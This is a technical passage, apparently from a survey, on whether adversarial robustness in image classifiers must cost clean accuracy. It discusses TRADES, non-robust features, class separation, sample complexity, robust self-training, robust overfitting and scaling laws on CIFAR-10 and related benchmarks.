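An attacked example can go wrong in two ways. Either the classifier already misclassifies it without an attack, or the classifier gets it right but the example lies within ε of the decision boundary, where the answer changes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the shares of examples in these two groups the natural error and the boundary error. Robust error is their sum:

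$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

Natural error is 1 minus clean accuracy, and robust error is 1 minus robust accuracy. The split alone does not imply a trade-off, because both parts could be zero. Zhang and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which both cannot be zero at once. The input x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the label alternates between negative and positive in stripes of width ε. With ε = 0.05 there are 20 stripes.

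| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes exactly | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The classifier that follows the stripes is always right on clean inputs, but every point is within ε of the edge of a stripe, so the attacker can always change the classifier's answer. The constant classifier is wrong half the time, and no attack can increase its error rate.

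The conflict arises because the stripes are so narrow. If two inputs with different labels are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them, where the classifier can give only one answer, so it must fail on at least one of them. Suppose instead that ε = 0.01 and there are ten stripes of width 0.1. The classifier that follows the stripes then has a robust error of 18%, because 0.02 of the line is vulnerable around each of the nine edges. No classifier does better, because each point within 0.02 to the left of an edge can be paired with the point 0.02 to its right, and any classifier must fail on at least one point in each pair. Touching classes therefore limit robustness here without producing a trade-off, since the most accurate classifier is also among the most robust.

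Zhang and colleagues turned their split into a training method called TRADES, which minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_w(x_i),\, f_w(x_i+\delta_i)\big)\Big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on clean inputs. The second compares the network's output on a clean input with its output on the altered one, without using the true label. Lowering it pushes the decision boundary away from the data. The search for δ starts from a slightly randomised copy of the input, because at the input itself the two outputs are identical and the slope is zero. The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the balance between the two terms. In the example with narrow stripes, a β near zero favours a classifier that follows the stripes, and a very large β favours one that gives the same answer everywhere.

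They trained one type of network on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and measured robust accuracy with 20 steps of PGD. Expressed as errors, three of the results are:

| β | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

On MNIST, the same increase in β lowered clean accuracy by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The CIFAR-10 figures show a clear trade-off among networks trained this way, but they don't show whether another method could lower both errors at once.

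### Fragile features in photographs

If photographs resemble the task with one strong feature, they should contain features that predict the label well but that a small change to the image can reverse. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) looked for such features in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. Its usefulness is the average of y·f(x). A feature is robust if this average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each input, and non-robust if it is useful on clean inputs but not under attack.

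In the artificial task with ε = 0.06, an attack reduces the strong feature's usefulness from 0.90 to 0.84 and each weak feature's from about 0.03 to −0.03. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for its usefulness on clean data, so the strong feature's robustness gives it no advantage.

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to remove the fragile features from CIFAR-10. For each training picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until its activations in the second-to-last layer of an adversarially trained network matched those of the original. They gave the new picture the original's label. Ordinary training on these pictures produced a network with good clean accuracy and substantial robustness on the normal test set. When they repeated the procedure using an ordinary network's activations, the resulting network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

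Their second experiment instead made the fragile features the only useful ones. They took each training picture, chose a target class, and made a small adversarial change so that an ordinary network assigned the picture to that class. They then relabelled the picture with the target class, so one that still looked like a dog to a person might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels. They did this for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's classes into broader ones such as "dog" and "bird".

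| Training data | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, target class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the strongest evidence, because if every dog in the training data is labelled "cat", a network that relies on the visible shape of a dog will call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The 43.7% must therefore come from patterns in the adversarial changes that also occur in ordinary pictures. This is less certain with random targets, because the changes may also add a little of the target class's robust features. Gabriel Goh found that such leakage accounts for a small amount of the accuracy.

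Some adversarial examples do not exploit predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed examples of this kind, and that a new network cannot learn to classify from them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one set of weights. Removing such a bug need not reduce accuracy.

A natural explanation for why robust networks lose accuracy is that adversarial training discourages them from using fragile features. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) cites recent work which found that adversarially trained networks represent fewer features and that the ones they drop are mostly non-robust. But the experiments don't show that the loss is unavoidable. That would require the robust features to be insufficient without the fragile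 ones, which corresponds to p being below 1 in the artificial task. The relabelling experiment measures how much a network can learn from fragile features, not the best accuracy a classifier could reach with robust ones. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a task with fragile features in which adversarial training finds a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier that ordinary training misses.

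### How far apart are the classes?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that such a classifier exists for real images too. If pictures of different classes are more than 2ε apart, an attacker cannot make two of them identical. They therefore measured the L-infinity distance (the largest difference in any pixel value) between each picture and the nearest training picture of another class. Their datasets included SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

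| Dataset | Usual ε | 2ε | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Any two CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes differ by at least 54 of the 255 brightness steps in at least one pixel, while an attacker who alters both pictures can close a gap of only 16 steps. For SVHN and Restricted ImageNet, Yang and colleagues left out a few pictures, mostly noisy ones and duplicates with conflicting labels.

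They then proved that a classifier can be perfectly accurate, and perfectly robust to attacks of size less than r, if every possible input of one class is at least 2r from every possible input of any other class. The classifier chooses the class that contains the closest possible input. An unaltered picture is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the others. An attack of size less than r changes each of these distances by less than r, so the picture's own class is still the closest. The classes in the artificial task cannot be separated in this way, because normal distributions extend without limit and therefore overlap. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification.

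The proof is correct, but it concerns all possible inputs, while the measurements cover only the pictures in the datasets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that one must assume the datasets are representative. That assumption matters a great deal, because points in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually far apart whatever their labels. Suppose we drew 50,000 examples from the artificial task with d = 10,000. In each weak feature, two examples from different classes differ by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the largest of 10,000 such differences is nearly always above 4. All pairs from different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart, and 2ε is only 0.12, so the sample would easily pass the separation test even though no accurate and robust classifier exists for that task.

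Yang and colleagues' own control experiment, in which they gave the CIFAR-10 pictures random labels and measured the distances again, supports the same conclusion. The smallest distance between differently labelled training pictures fell from 0.212 to 0.125, still twice the required 0.062, even though nobody can predict random labels on new pictures. The average distance from a training picture to the nearest one with a different label was 0.479 with the true labels and 0.476 with random ones. On CIFAR-10, these distances evidently depend little on what a picture shows.

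They also trained networks on the test images. The CIFAR-10 network reached 100% clean accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy on those images. This shows that a network of ordinary size can be both accurate and robust on those 10,000 images, but it may have memorised them.

The measurements show that, apart from the few exclusions, no two pictures in these benchmarks are so close that a robust classifier must misclassify one of them, so such conflicts do not explain the observed losses in accuracy. Whether a rule exists that is both accurate and robust on new pictures remains open. Yang and colleagues attribute the losses to current training methods, particularly their poor generalisation, and *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) similarly locates the difficulty in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

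### Are current classifiers too simple?

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) assumes that accurate and robust image classifiers exist and proposes that they are more complex than the classifiers developers train. If so, simple classifiers could show a trade-off between accuracy and robustness even though the task does not require one.

Nakkiran's first example closely resembles the task with many weak features. Each of n features equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49, and the attacker may change each by up to ½. With n = 22,500, the sum of the features has mean 450y and a standard deviation of about 150, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. But the attacker can shift the sum by 11,250, which is nearly always enough to flip its sign. Nakkiran proved that no linear classifier can have a robust error close to zero here.

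A more complex classifier avoids this problem. It first rounds each feature to +1 or −1, whichever is closer, and this undoes the attack completely. It then adds up the rounded features. Its accuracy is 99.9% with or without the attack.

Among linear classifiers, by contrast, the trade-off is severe. A classifier that uses a single feature is right 51% of the time, with or without the attack, because the attack cannot reverse the feature's sign. One that adds up three features is right 51.5% of the time on clean inputs but only 13% of the time under attack. The attacker can lower the sum by 1.5, so the classifier is right only when all three features agree with the label.

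The weak features in Nakkiran's artificial task take only two widely separated values, so a classifier can work out what they were before an attack. In the other task they are normally distributed and can take any value, so an attacked feature looks just like an unattacked one from the other class, and the classifier can't recover the original. Raw pixel values are closer to the second case, because neighbouring brightness levels all occur in ordinary photographs. But a picture's pixels depend on one another in complicated ways, and a sufficiently complex classifier might use these dependencies to undo an attack. Measurements of individual pixels can't show whether this is possible.

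Since rounding is an easy fix, Nakkiran added an example in which robustness is far harder to achieve than accuracy. The input contains a string of bits and one extra number, and the label is a complicated function of the bits. The extra number also reveals the label, but only through a difference of size ε, which an attacker can erase. An ordinary classifier uses the extra number and is always right. A robust one has to calculate the function from the bits, and for some functions the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of bits. Nakkiran considers such a hard function unlikely in nature, and suggests that a more realistic one would merely be too hard for networks of a certain size.

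Evidence from neural networks partly supports him. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that more complex models tended to be more robust to gradient-based attacks, including FGSM and PGD. However, reducing complexity sometimes improved robustness to Pixle, an attack that uses only the network's output scores.

A network complex enough to represent the robust rule may still fail to learn it. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an artificial task in which simple features are enough to withstand small attacks, but withstanding larger ones requires complex features as well. Under small attacks, adversarially trained networks relied entirely on the simple features. Under larger ones, they got 50% of examples right, no better than guessing, even though a perfectly robust classifier existed. Poor accuracy in robust networks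 is therefore weak evidence that the task itself forces a trade-off.

### How far does the decision boundary move?

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, allow any decision rule, not just simple classifiers. For two classes, they compare the Bayes classifier, which has the best possible clean accuracy, with the classifier that has the lowest robust error. They prove that, within any bounded region, the two decision boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart if the Bayes boundary has corners, and at most a constant times ε apart if it is smooth.

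They measure the distance between boundaries rather than the loss of accuracy, but their assumptions also limit that loss. Both classes are equally likely at the Bayes boundary and nearly so close to it, so a classifier that picks the less likely class there does only slightly worse than the best one. If the boundary moves by a distance t, the extra error grows roughly with t². With a smooth boundary, the loss of clean accuracy in a bounded region therefore shrinks like ε², so halving a small ε would cut the maximum loss to about a quarter.

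This does not contradict the theorem about strong and weak features. The size of the attack relative to the data can explain the difference. Morris and colleagues hold the data fixed and describe what happens as ε shrinks, whereas the earlier conflict requires ε to be at least 2η. The striped example likewise ties the width of the stripes to ε. Morris and colleagues also assume that inputs have a continuous density, which rules out a strong feature with only two values. Their wider choice of classifiers cannot explain the difference, because the theorem covers every classifier, although they describe it as a result about linear ones.

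Their guarantee is hard to use for photographs. An earlier bound by two of them was proportional to ε^(1/(d+2)), where d is now the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 picture, which has 3,072 input values, and ε = 8/255, this factor is 0.999. The new factors are 0.18 for a boundary with corners and 0.03 for a smooth one, but each is multiplied by an unknown constant. In the smooth case the constant typically grows in proportion to d, so the bound is about 3,072 × 8/255, or 96, times the rest of the constant. Two pictures can never be more than 1 apart in L-infinity distance, so the bound is informative only if the rest of the constant is below about 0.01.

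The version for finite data needs even more training examples than Xu and Mannor's bound. It needs at least on the order of ε^(−1.5d), which is about 10^6,900 for CIFAR-10.

Real images probably violate the assumptions as well. The theorem requires every point in the input space to have positive probability density, but photographs occupy only a tiny part of that space. It also requires the two classes to overlap at the Bayes boundary, whereas Yang and colleagues' argument requires an empty gap between classes, so the two defences of robust classifiers cannot both apply to the same data.

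### Human vision as evidence

Nakkiran believes that a classifier can be both accurate and robust, since people seem to be both. Changes of 8/255 rarely prevent a person from recognising a picture. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore.

Human vision suggests that a robust classifier can be at least as accurate as a person. If so, any unavoidable loss of accuracy on a benchmark should be no larger than the difference between the best network and a careful human. This doesn't show that a robust classifier could match the best network. The evidence is also indirect, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to the pixels and use it to search for the worst change, as PGD does with a network.

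Even if a perfect robust classifier exists, today's networks may still lose accuracy when they are made robust. Tsipras and colleagues point out that if a network owes part of its accuracy to fragile features, it will lose that part when adversarial training stops it from using them, unless it learns robust ones instead.

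## Does robustness need more data and larger models?

Developers don't know the exact distribution of the data, so they have to infer the best classifier from a limited number of examples. As a result, robust training can reduce accuracy even when a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists. If limited data causes much of this loss of accuracy, more data should reduce it. This has happened on CIFAR-10, where larger datasets, larger networks and better training considerably raised both robust and clean accuracy between 2017 and 2024, though further gains have become very expensive.

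### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed an artificial two-class task. The label y is +1 or −1, and each of the d features has a normal distribution with mean yθᵢ and standard deviation σ. The vector θ, the centre of the positive class, has length √d. If d = 10,000, every θᵢ is +1 or −1, and σ = 6, a single feature points to the correct label only 57% of the time.

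Suppose the developer has one labelled example, (x₁, y₁). The simplest classifier uses the weights w = y₁x₁ and predicts the sign of w·x. Each weight equals θᵢ plus random noise about six times as large, but most of the noise cancels out across the 10,000 weights. On a new example, the margin y(w·x) therefore has a mean of about 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 3,650, so the classifier is right 99.7% of the time.

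An attacker who can change every feature by ε lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Noise in the weights does not cancel in this sum, because a large weight helps the attacker whatever its sign. The sum is 10,000 for the true centre θ but about 48,500 for the weights learned from one example. With ε = 0.25, the attack lowers the margin by 2,500 for the true centre and by 12,100 for the learned weights, which is more than the mean margin. Averaging n examples divides the noise in each weight by √n, which gives the following results.

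| Training examples | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 28% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 69% |
| 5 | over 99.9% | 99.4% |

The difference grows with the number of features, d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that if σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy, while averaging on the order of ε²√d examples gives 99% robust accuracy. With 100 million features and σ = 60, one example gives 99.7% clean accuracy, but 99% robust accuracy takes about 170 examples.

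No other learning algorithm can do much better. "Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" proves that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, the expected robust accuracy of any learning algorithm is hardly better than guessing. The proof draws θ at random, so the developer knows nothing about it in advance. After n examples, the developer's best estimate of θ is a vector m. Given these examples, new positive examples are normally distributed around m and new negative ones around −m, with the same spread. If no entry of m is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract m from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, and the developer can't tell them apart.

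The rest of the argument estimates the size of the entries of m. Their standard deviation is √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of the d entries is about √(2 ln d) times that. When σ² is proportional to √d, the largest entry stays below ε until n reaches the order of ε²√d/log d. The attack doesn't depend on the classifier, so one change per class defeats every algorithm trained on those examples.

This result explains why robustness on training data may not carry over to new data. It doesn't explain a loss of clean accuracy, because the classifier trained on one example is still highly accurate on clean inputs. Schmidt and colleagues saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network withstood attacks on nearly all its training pictures but only 47% of test pictures, although its clean test accuracy was about 87%. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training pictures, clean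 accuracy levelled off with significantly fewer pictures than robust accuracy.

How much extra data robustness needs depends heavily on the task. If every feature is exactly +1 or −1, as in Nakkiran's example, rounding undoes the attack, and a single example is again enough for robustness. MNIST pixels are mostly near black or white, and adding a layer that thresholds them greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed for robustness, but the same layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

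At the other extreme, *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* describes a task for which a perfectly robust classifier exists, but learning one takes exponentially many examples. Like Nakkiran's task, it uses a string of bits and one faint extra feature, but the function that turns the bits into a label is chosen at random, so a developer has to learn it from examples. With 22 bits there are about 4.2 million strings, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. A developer who cannot use the faint feature has to guess the label of any other string, so robust accuracy averages at most 50.6%.

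### How correct extra data can raise clean error

Adversarial training trains a network on altered inputs and their labels. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) showed that this can raise the error on clean data even when the labels are correct and the extra information seems as if it could only help. A follow-up, *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, reduces the effect to a linear problem with three inputs. The example below has the same structure as that problem, but its numbers are invented.

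The model must predict y = x₁ + x₃, so the true weights are (1, 0, 1). The inputs are independent and normal with mean 0, and x₁ has variance 1 while x₂ has variance 9. An attacker may change an input by adding or subtracting (1, 1, −1). Neither change affects x₁ + x₃, so the true rule is perfectly accurate and robust.

Now suppose the only training example is (0, 0, 1), with y = 1. Many weight vectors fit it exactly, and the developer uses the shortest one, as a simple stand-in for the implicit bias of real training methods. Standard training gives the weights (0, 0, 1). The weight on x₁ is zero, so the mean squared error on clean data is the variance of x₁, which is 1.

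Robust training adds the altered example (1, 1, 0), also with y = 1. The first two weights must now add up to 1, and the shortest solution is (½, ½, 1). The attacker's changes no longer affect the prediction, because ½ + ½ − 1 = 0. But the prediction is wrong by (x₂ − x₁)/2, so the mean squared error on clean data is (9 + 1)/4 = 2.5, which is two and a half times what it was before training included this correctly labelled example.

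The altered example determined only the sum of the first two weights, and choosing the shortest vector split that sum equally between them. Half of it went to x₂, which should have no weight. Because x₂ varies a lot, this mistake causes a large error. If x₂ also had variance 1, the extra example would have cut the error from 1 to 0.5. In this setup, the extra example increases the error when the variance of x₂ is more than three times that of x₁.

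For linear models with noise-free targets, the follow-up gives an exact formula for the benefit of extra data:

$$\text{error}_{\text{standard}} - \text{error}_{\text{augmented}} = v^\top \Sigma v + 2u^\top \Sigma v.$$

The vector v is the part of the true weights that the extra data reveals, u is the part that remains unknown, and Σ is the inputs' covariance matrix. The first term is never negative. The second can be, because errors in v and u may have cancelled before the extra data was added. In the example, v = (½, ½, 0) and u = (½, −½, 0). Standard training missed both, but their contributions to the weight on x₂ cancelled, so that weight happened to be correct. Learning v without u removed the cancellation. The two terms are 2.5 and −4, which add up to the observed change of −1.5.

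This trade-off comes only from the shortage of data. The model is flexible enough to represent the true rule, and two more labelled examples in suitable directions would determine all the weights. Raghunathan and colleagues saw a trade-off reverse with more data in a simulated problem whose true function is a staircase. With 40 examples, standard training fitted a straight line through the middle of the stairs and predicted well. Robust training had to fit a flat line across each step in the training data, and it extrapolated badly to the other steps. With 25,000 examples, the training data covered every step, and robust training had a lower clean error than standard training.

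### Why unlabelled data can repair the damage

The mistake in the three-input example was to put weight on an input with a high variance. A developer can measure variances without any labels, so unlabelled inputs can help to avoid it. Robust self-training uses them in three steps:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled data.
2. Use it to assign labels to the unlabelled inputs.
3. Train a robust model on both sets.

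For the linear problem, this means choosing the weight vector whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the standard model's, among those that fit the labelled example and give predictions that the attacker's changes don't affect. The candidates are (a, 1 − a, 1) for any number a. Their mean squared difference from the standard model's predictions is a² + 9(1 − a)², which is smallest at a = 0.9.

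| Training | Weights | Clean error | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 3.6 |
| Robust | (½, ½, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Robust self-training | (0.9, 0.1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 |

*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* proves that self-training never has a higher clean error than the standard model in this setting. The candidates form a flat set that contains the true weights. Self-training chooses the candidate closest to the standard model, where distance is the mean squared difference in predictions. This choice is a perpendicular projection onto the set, which cannot move a point further from any member of the set, so the result is at least as close to the true weights as the standard model was. Its error under attack equals its clean error because the attacker's changes do not affect its predictions.

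The theorem assumes a linear model, noise-free targets and enough unlabelled inputs to know their variances exactly. None of these assumptions holds for neural networks, so whether the method works for them has to be tested by experiment.

Raghunathan and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of CIFAR-10, some with a fortieth of the training images, using attack limits from 1/255 to 4/255. The difference in clean accuracy between standard and adversarial training shrank as the subsets grew. They conclude that enough data would eliminate this difference.

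That extrapolation is uncertain. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) proved for two simple data models that more examples can first widen the difference between robust and standard models, and worked out when it begins to shrink. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) distinguishes weak attackers, for whom the difference eventually disappears, from strong ones who can change the true answer. Against strong attackers, some loss remains even with unlimited data, as in the artificial tasks of Tsipras and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues. A shrinking difference on up to 50,000 images is consistent with either outcome, particularly since the experiment used smaller perturbation limits than the usual 8/255.

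### Robust overfitting and early stopping

A network's robustness on new data also depends on when training stops. Developers usually train ordinary networks for as long as they can, because test performance tends to keep improving. In adversarial training, training this long leads to robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues measured in detail.

Their CIFAR-10 run followed a common schedule that cuts the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, after 100 and 150 passes through the training data. Robust accuracy on the test set jumped to 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training. The pattern was similar on other datasets.

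| Dataset | L-infinity limit | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Under an L2 limit of 128/255, the drop on CIFAR-10 was only 2.7 points. Reducing the learning rate more gradually smoothed the curves and lowered the peak, but did not prevent the decline.

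The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the version of the network from around the peak. Choosing that version by its test accuracy would be cheating, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training pictures and used them to decide when to stop. For a smaller network, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, almost the same as the 53.3% of the version that did best on that set.

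Rice and colleagues also conclude that early stopping could match the gains of virtually all the newer methods at the time. Zhang and colleagues had reported 56.6% robust accuracy for one such method, TRADES, well above the published figure for plain adversarial training with PGD. But that result came from a network saved before the end of training, and when Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Plain adversarial training, stopped at its best point, reached 57.7% with the same type of network and the same 20-step attack.

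They also tried the usual remedies for overfitting on the smaller network, including penalising large weights, blanking out part of each picture, and blending pairs of pictures. Without early stopping, none of these ended with robust accuracy above 51.2%, and combining them with early stopping added little. The exception was extra unlabelled pictures, which raised robust accuracy to 59.8% when combined with early stopping.

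Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, attribute the decline to memorisation. They ranked the CIFAR-10 training pictures by how often a network got them wrong during training. The network largely failed to fit the 10,000 hardest pictures under attack until the first cut in the learning rate. At that point, its robust accuracy began to rise on those pictures and fall on the test set. Robust accuracy on the 10,000 easiest pictures hardly changed. Removing the hard pictures at that stage improved robustness on the test set, which is evidence that they help cause the decline.

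An attack makes all pictures harder to fit, but Lee and colleagues show that it affects pictures near the decision boundary most. This would explain why overfitting is worse when the attacker's limit is larger. They propose keeping the hard pictures but training the network to be less certain of their labels. Wu and colleagues' adversarial weight perturbation is another remedy for robust overfitting.

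### Unlabelled and generated pictures

Labels are expensive, but much of the data for robust training can be unlabelled. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, split robust error into two parts, much as Zhang and colleagues did, and noted that the part measuring stability under attack does not depend on the true label. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) tested the use of unlabelled data on CIFAR-10. Adding unlabelled pictures to 4,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy by 21.7%, which was more than 95% of the improvement from adding the same number of labelled pictures.

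Yair Carmon and co-authors applied robust self-training on a larger scale in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019). They trained on 500,000 images from 80 Million Tiny Images, an uncurated collection, alongside the CIFAR-10 training set. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* compares several training methods with and without these images, using one type of network and 20 steps of PGD at 8/255.

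| Training method | Clean, without extra pictures | Clean, with them | Robust, without extra pictures | Robust, with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 96.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 87.3% | 91.8% | 45.8% | 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 63.1% |

The extra pictures raised both clean and robust accuracy for both robust methods. Compared with a standard network trained on the same pictures, the loss in clean accuracy from robust training fell from 7.9 to 4.6 points with PGD and from 11.2 to 6.7 points with TRADES. Adding ten times as many pictures as CIFAR-10 has labelled ones therefore removed about 40% of the loss.

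The PGD row's gain in robust accuracy is probably not all due to the data, since early stopping alone gave Rice and colleagues 57.7% with the same type of network. The TRADES row is better evidence of the data's effect, because its starting figure already includes the gain from early stopping.

Since 2021, researchers have mostly used generated pictures instead of collected ones. They can make as many as they want with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic pictures. Sven Gowal and co-authors reported 63.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack with a million generated pictures. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues could not reproduce this figure in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023). They got 59.92% with the same settings, even after checking their code against the published version.

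Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, went much further, training their best network on 500 million pictures, most of them generated. It reached 73.71% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. The previous best robust accuracy they cite was 71.07%. Another of their networks trained on no real CIFAR-10 pictures and on each generated picture only once, which left it little opportunity to memorise any of them. It still reached 71.7% robust and 93.27% clean accuracy.

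These results are strong evidence that a shortage of data caused a large part of the original loss. They don't show that unlimited data would remove all of it, since the best ordinary networks have close to 100% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### How far can more data and computation go?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that relates a network's performance to its size, its data or its computation. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted such laws to results from 238 training runs. Their networks had between 6 million and 316 million weights, and most trained on between 5 million and 100 million generated pictures. One of their formulas for the loss is

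$$L = \frac{A}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{B}{D^{0.23}} + E,$$

where N is the number of weights and D the number of pictures. L combines the loss on clean and attacked test pictures, as in TRADES. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many pictures. Both B and E depend on the quality of the pictures, which the researchers measured by how closely the statistics of generated pictures match those of real ones.

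Progress is slow because the exponents are small. Doubling the number of weights reduces the first term by only about 15%, and doubling the number of pictures does the same for the second. With the fitted values, the formula predicts about 70% robust accuracy for a network with 100 million weights trained on 100 million pictures from their best generator. Making both ten times as large takes about 100 times as much computation and raises the predicted accuracy to only about 75%.

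For pictures as good as real ones, E is 0.48. A separate fit to their results converts this loss into a robust accuracy of about 90%, the ceiling they report. With their best generator, E rises to about 0.56, which lowers the ceiling to about 84%. Better generators could therefore raise robust accuracy by up to about six percentage points. But even with unlimited perfect pictures, they estimate that coming close to 90% would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024.

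To find out why there might be a ceiling, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network misclassified, and then the unattacked originals. Their accuracy was on average 25 percentage points lower on the attacked versions. If people labelled all the other attacked pictures correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, very close to the ceiling from the scaling law.

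The researchers classed 727 of the pictures as invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly show the labelled object. For 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong label as the network, for example because the attack had made a horse look like another animal. Without the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

This weakens the common assumption that a change of 8/255 leaves the true label unchanged. The assumption holds for most attacks on ordinary networks, where the changes look like faint noise, but an attack on a robust network often has to alter the visible object to succeed. If the true label changes, no amount of data would help, and a benchmark that still counts the old label as correct sets an impossible target.

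The close agreement between the two 90% figures may be partly a coincidence. Only three people took part, all from the research team, and the attack targeted the network rather than them. Attacks on a more robust network would also be different and might produce more invalid pictures. The scaling law extrapolates from runs of about 10²¹ operations to 10³⁰.

Debenedetti and colleagues had trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 a year earlier, with at most a million generated pictures. For the best robust accuracy at each level of computation, they fitted the power law

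$$\text{robust accuracy} = 50.86 \times C^{0.01},$$

where C is the amount of computation. Multiplying C by ten multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise their best result, 60.14%, by about 1.4 points. This formula has no ceiling and would eventually exceed 100%, so it can only describe a limited range. Taken literally, it puts 90% at more than 10¹⁷ times the computation of their best run.

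Progress since then has been much faster than the formula implies. Even allowing for rounding in the exponent, going from 60.14% to the 73.71% of 2024 should have taken several hundred thousand times as much computation. Bartoldson and colleagues needed far less because they also used hundreds of times as many generated pictures. The 2023 law describes what happens when a developer uses more computation on roughly the same data. Debenedetti and colleagues found that results improved much faster with computation when they used generated pictures, and they recommended more research on extra data.

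Data also matters under other threat models. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* used an L2 limit of 36/255 and networks designed so that, for some pictures, it can be proved that no permitted attack succeeds. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set raised the share of test pictures with such a proof by about five percentage points. Increasing computation alone helped much less.

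### How many parameters does a smooth fit need?

A network also needs enough weights to fit its data robustly. In 2021, Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved a general lower bound on this number, which they called a universal law of robustness. The law concerns a function's Lipschitz constant, the most its output can change per unit of distance between two inputs. A function with a small constant is smooth, so small changes to its input have little effect on its output.

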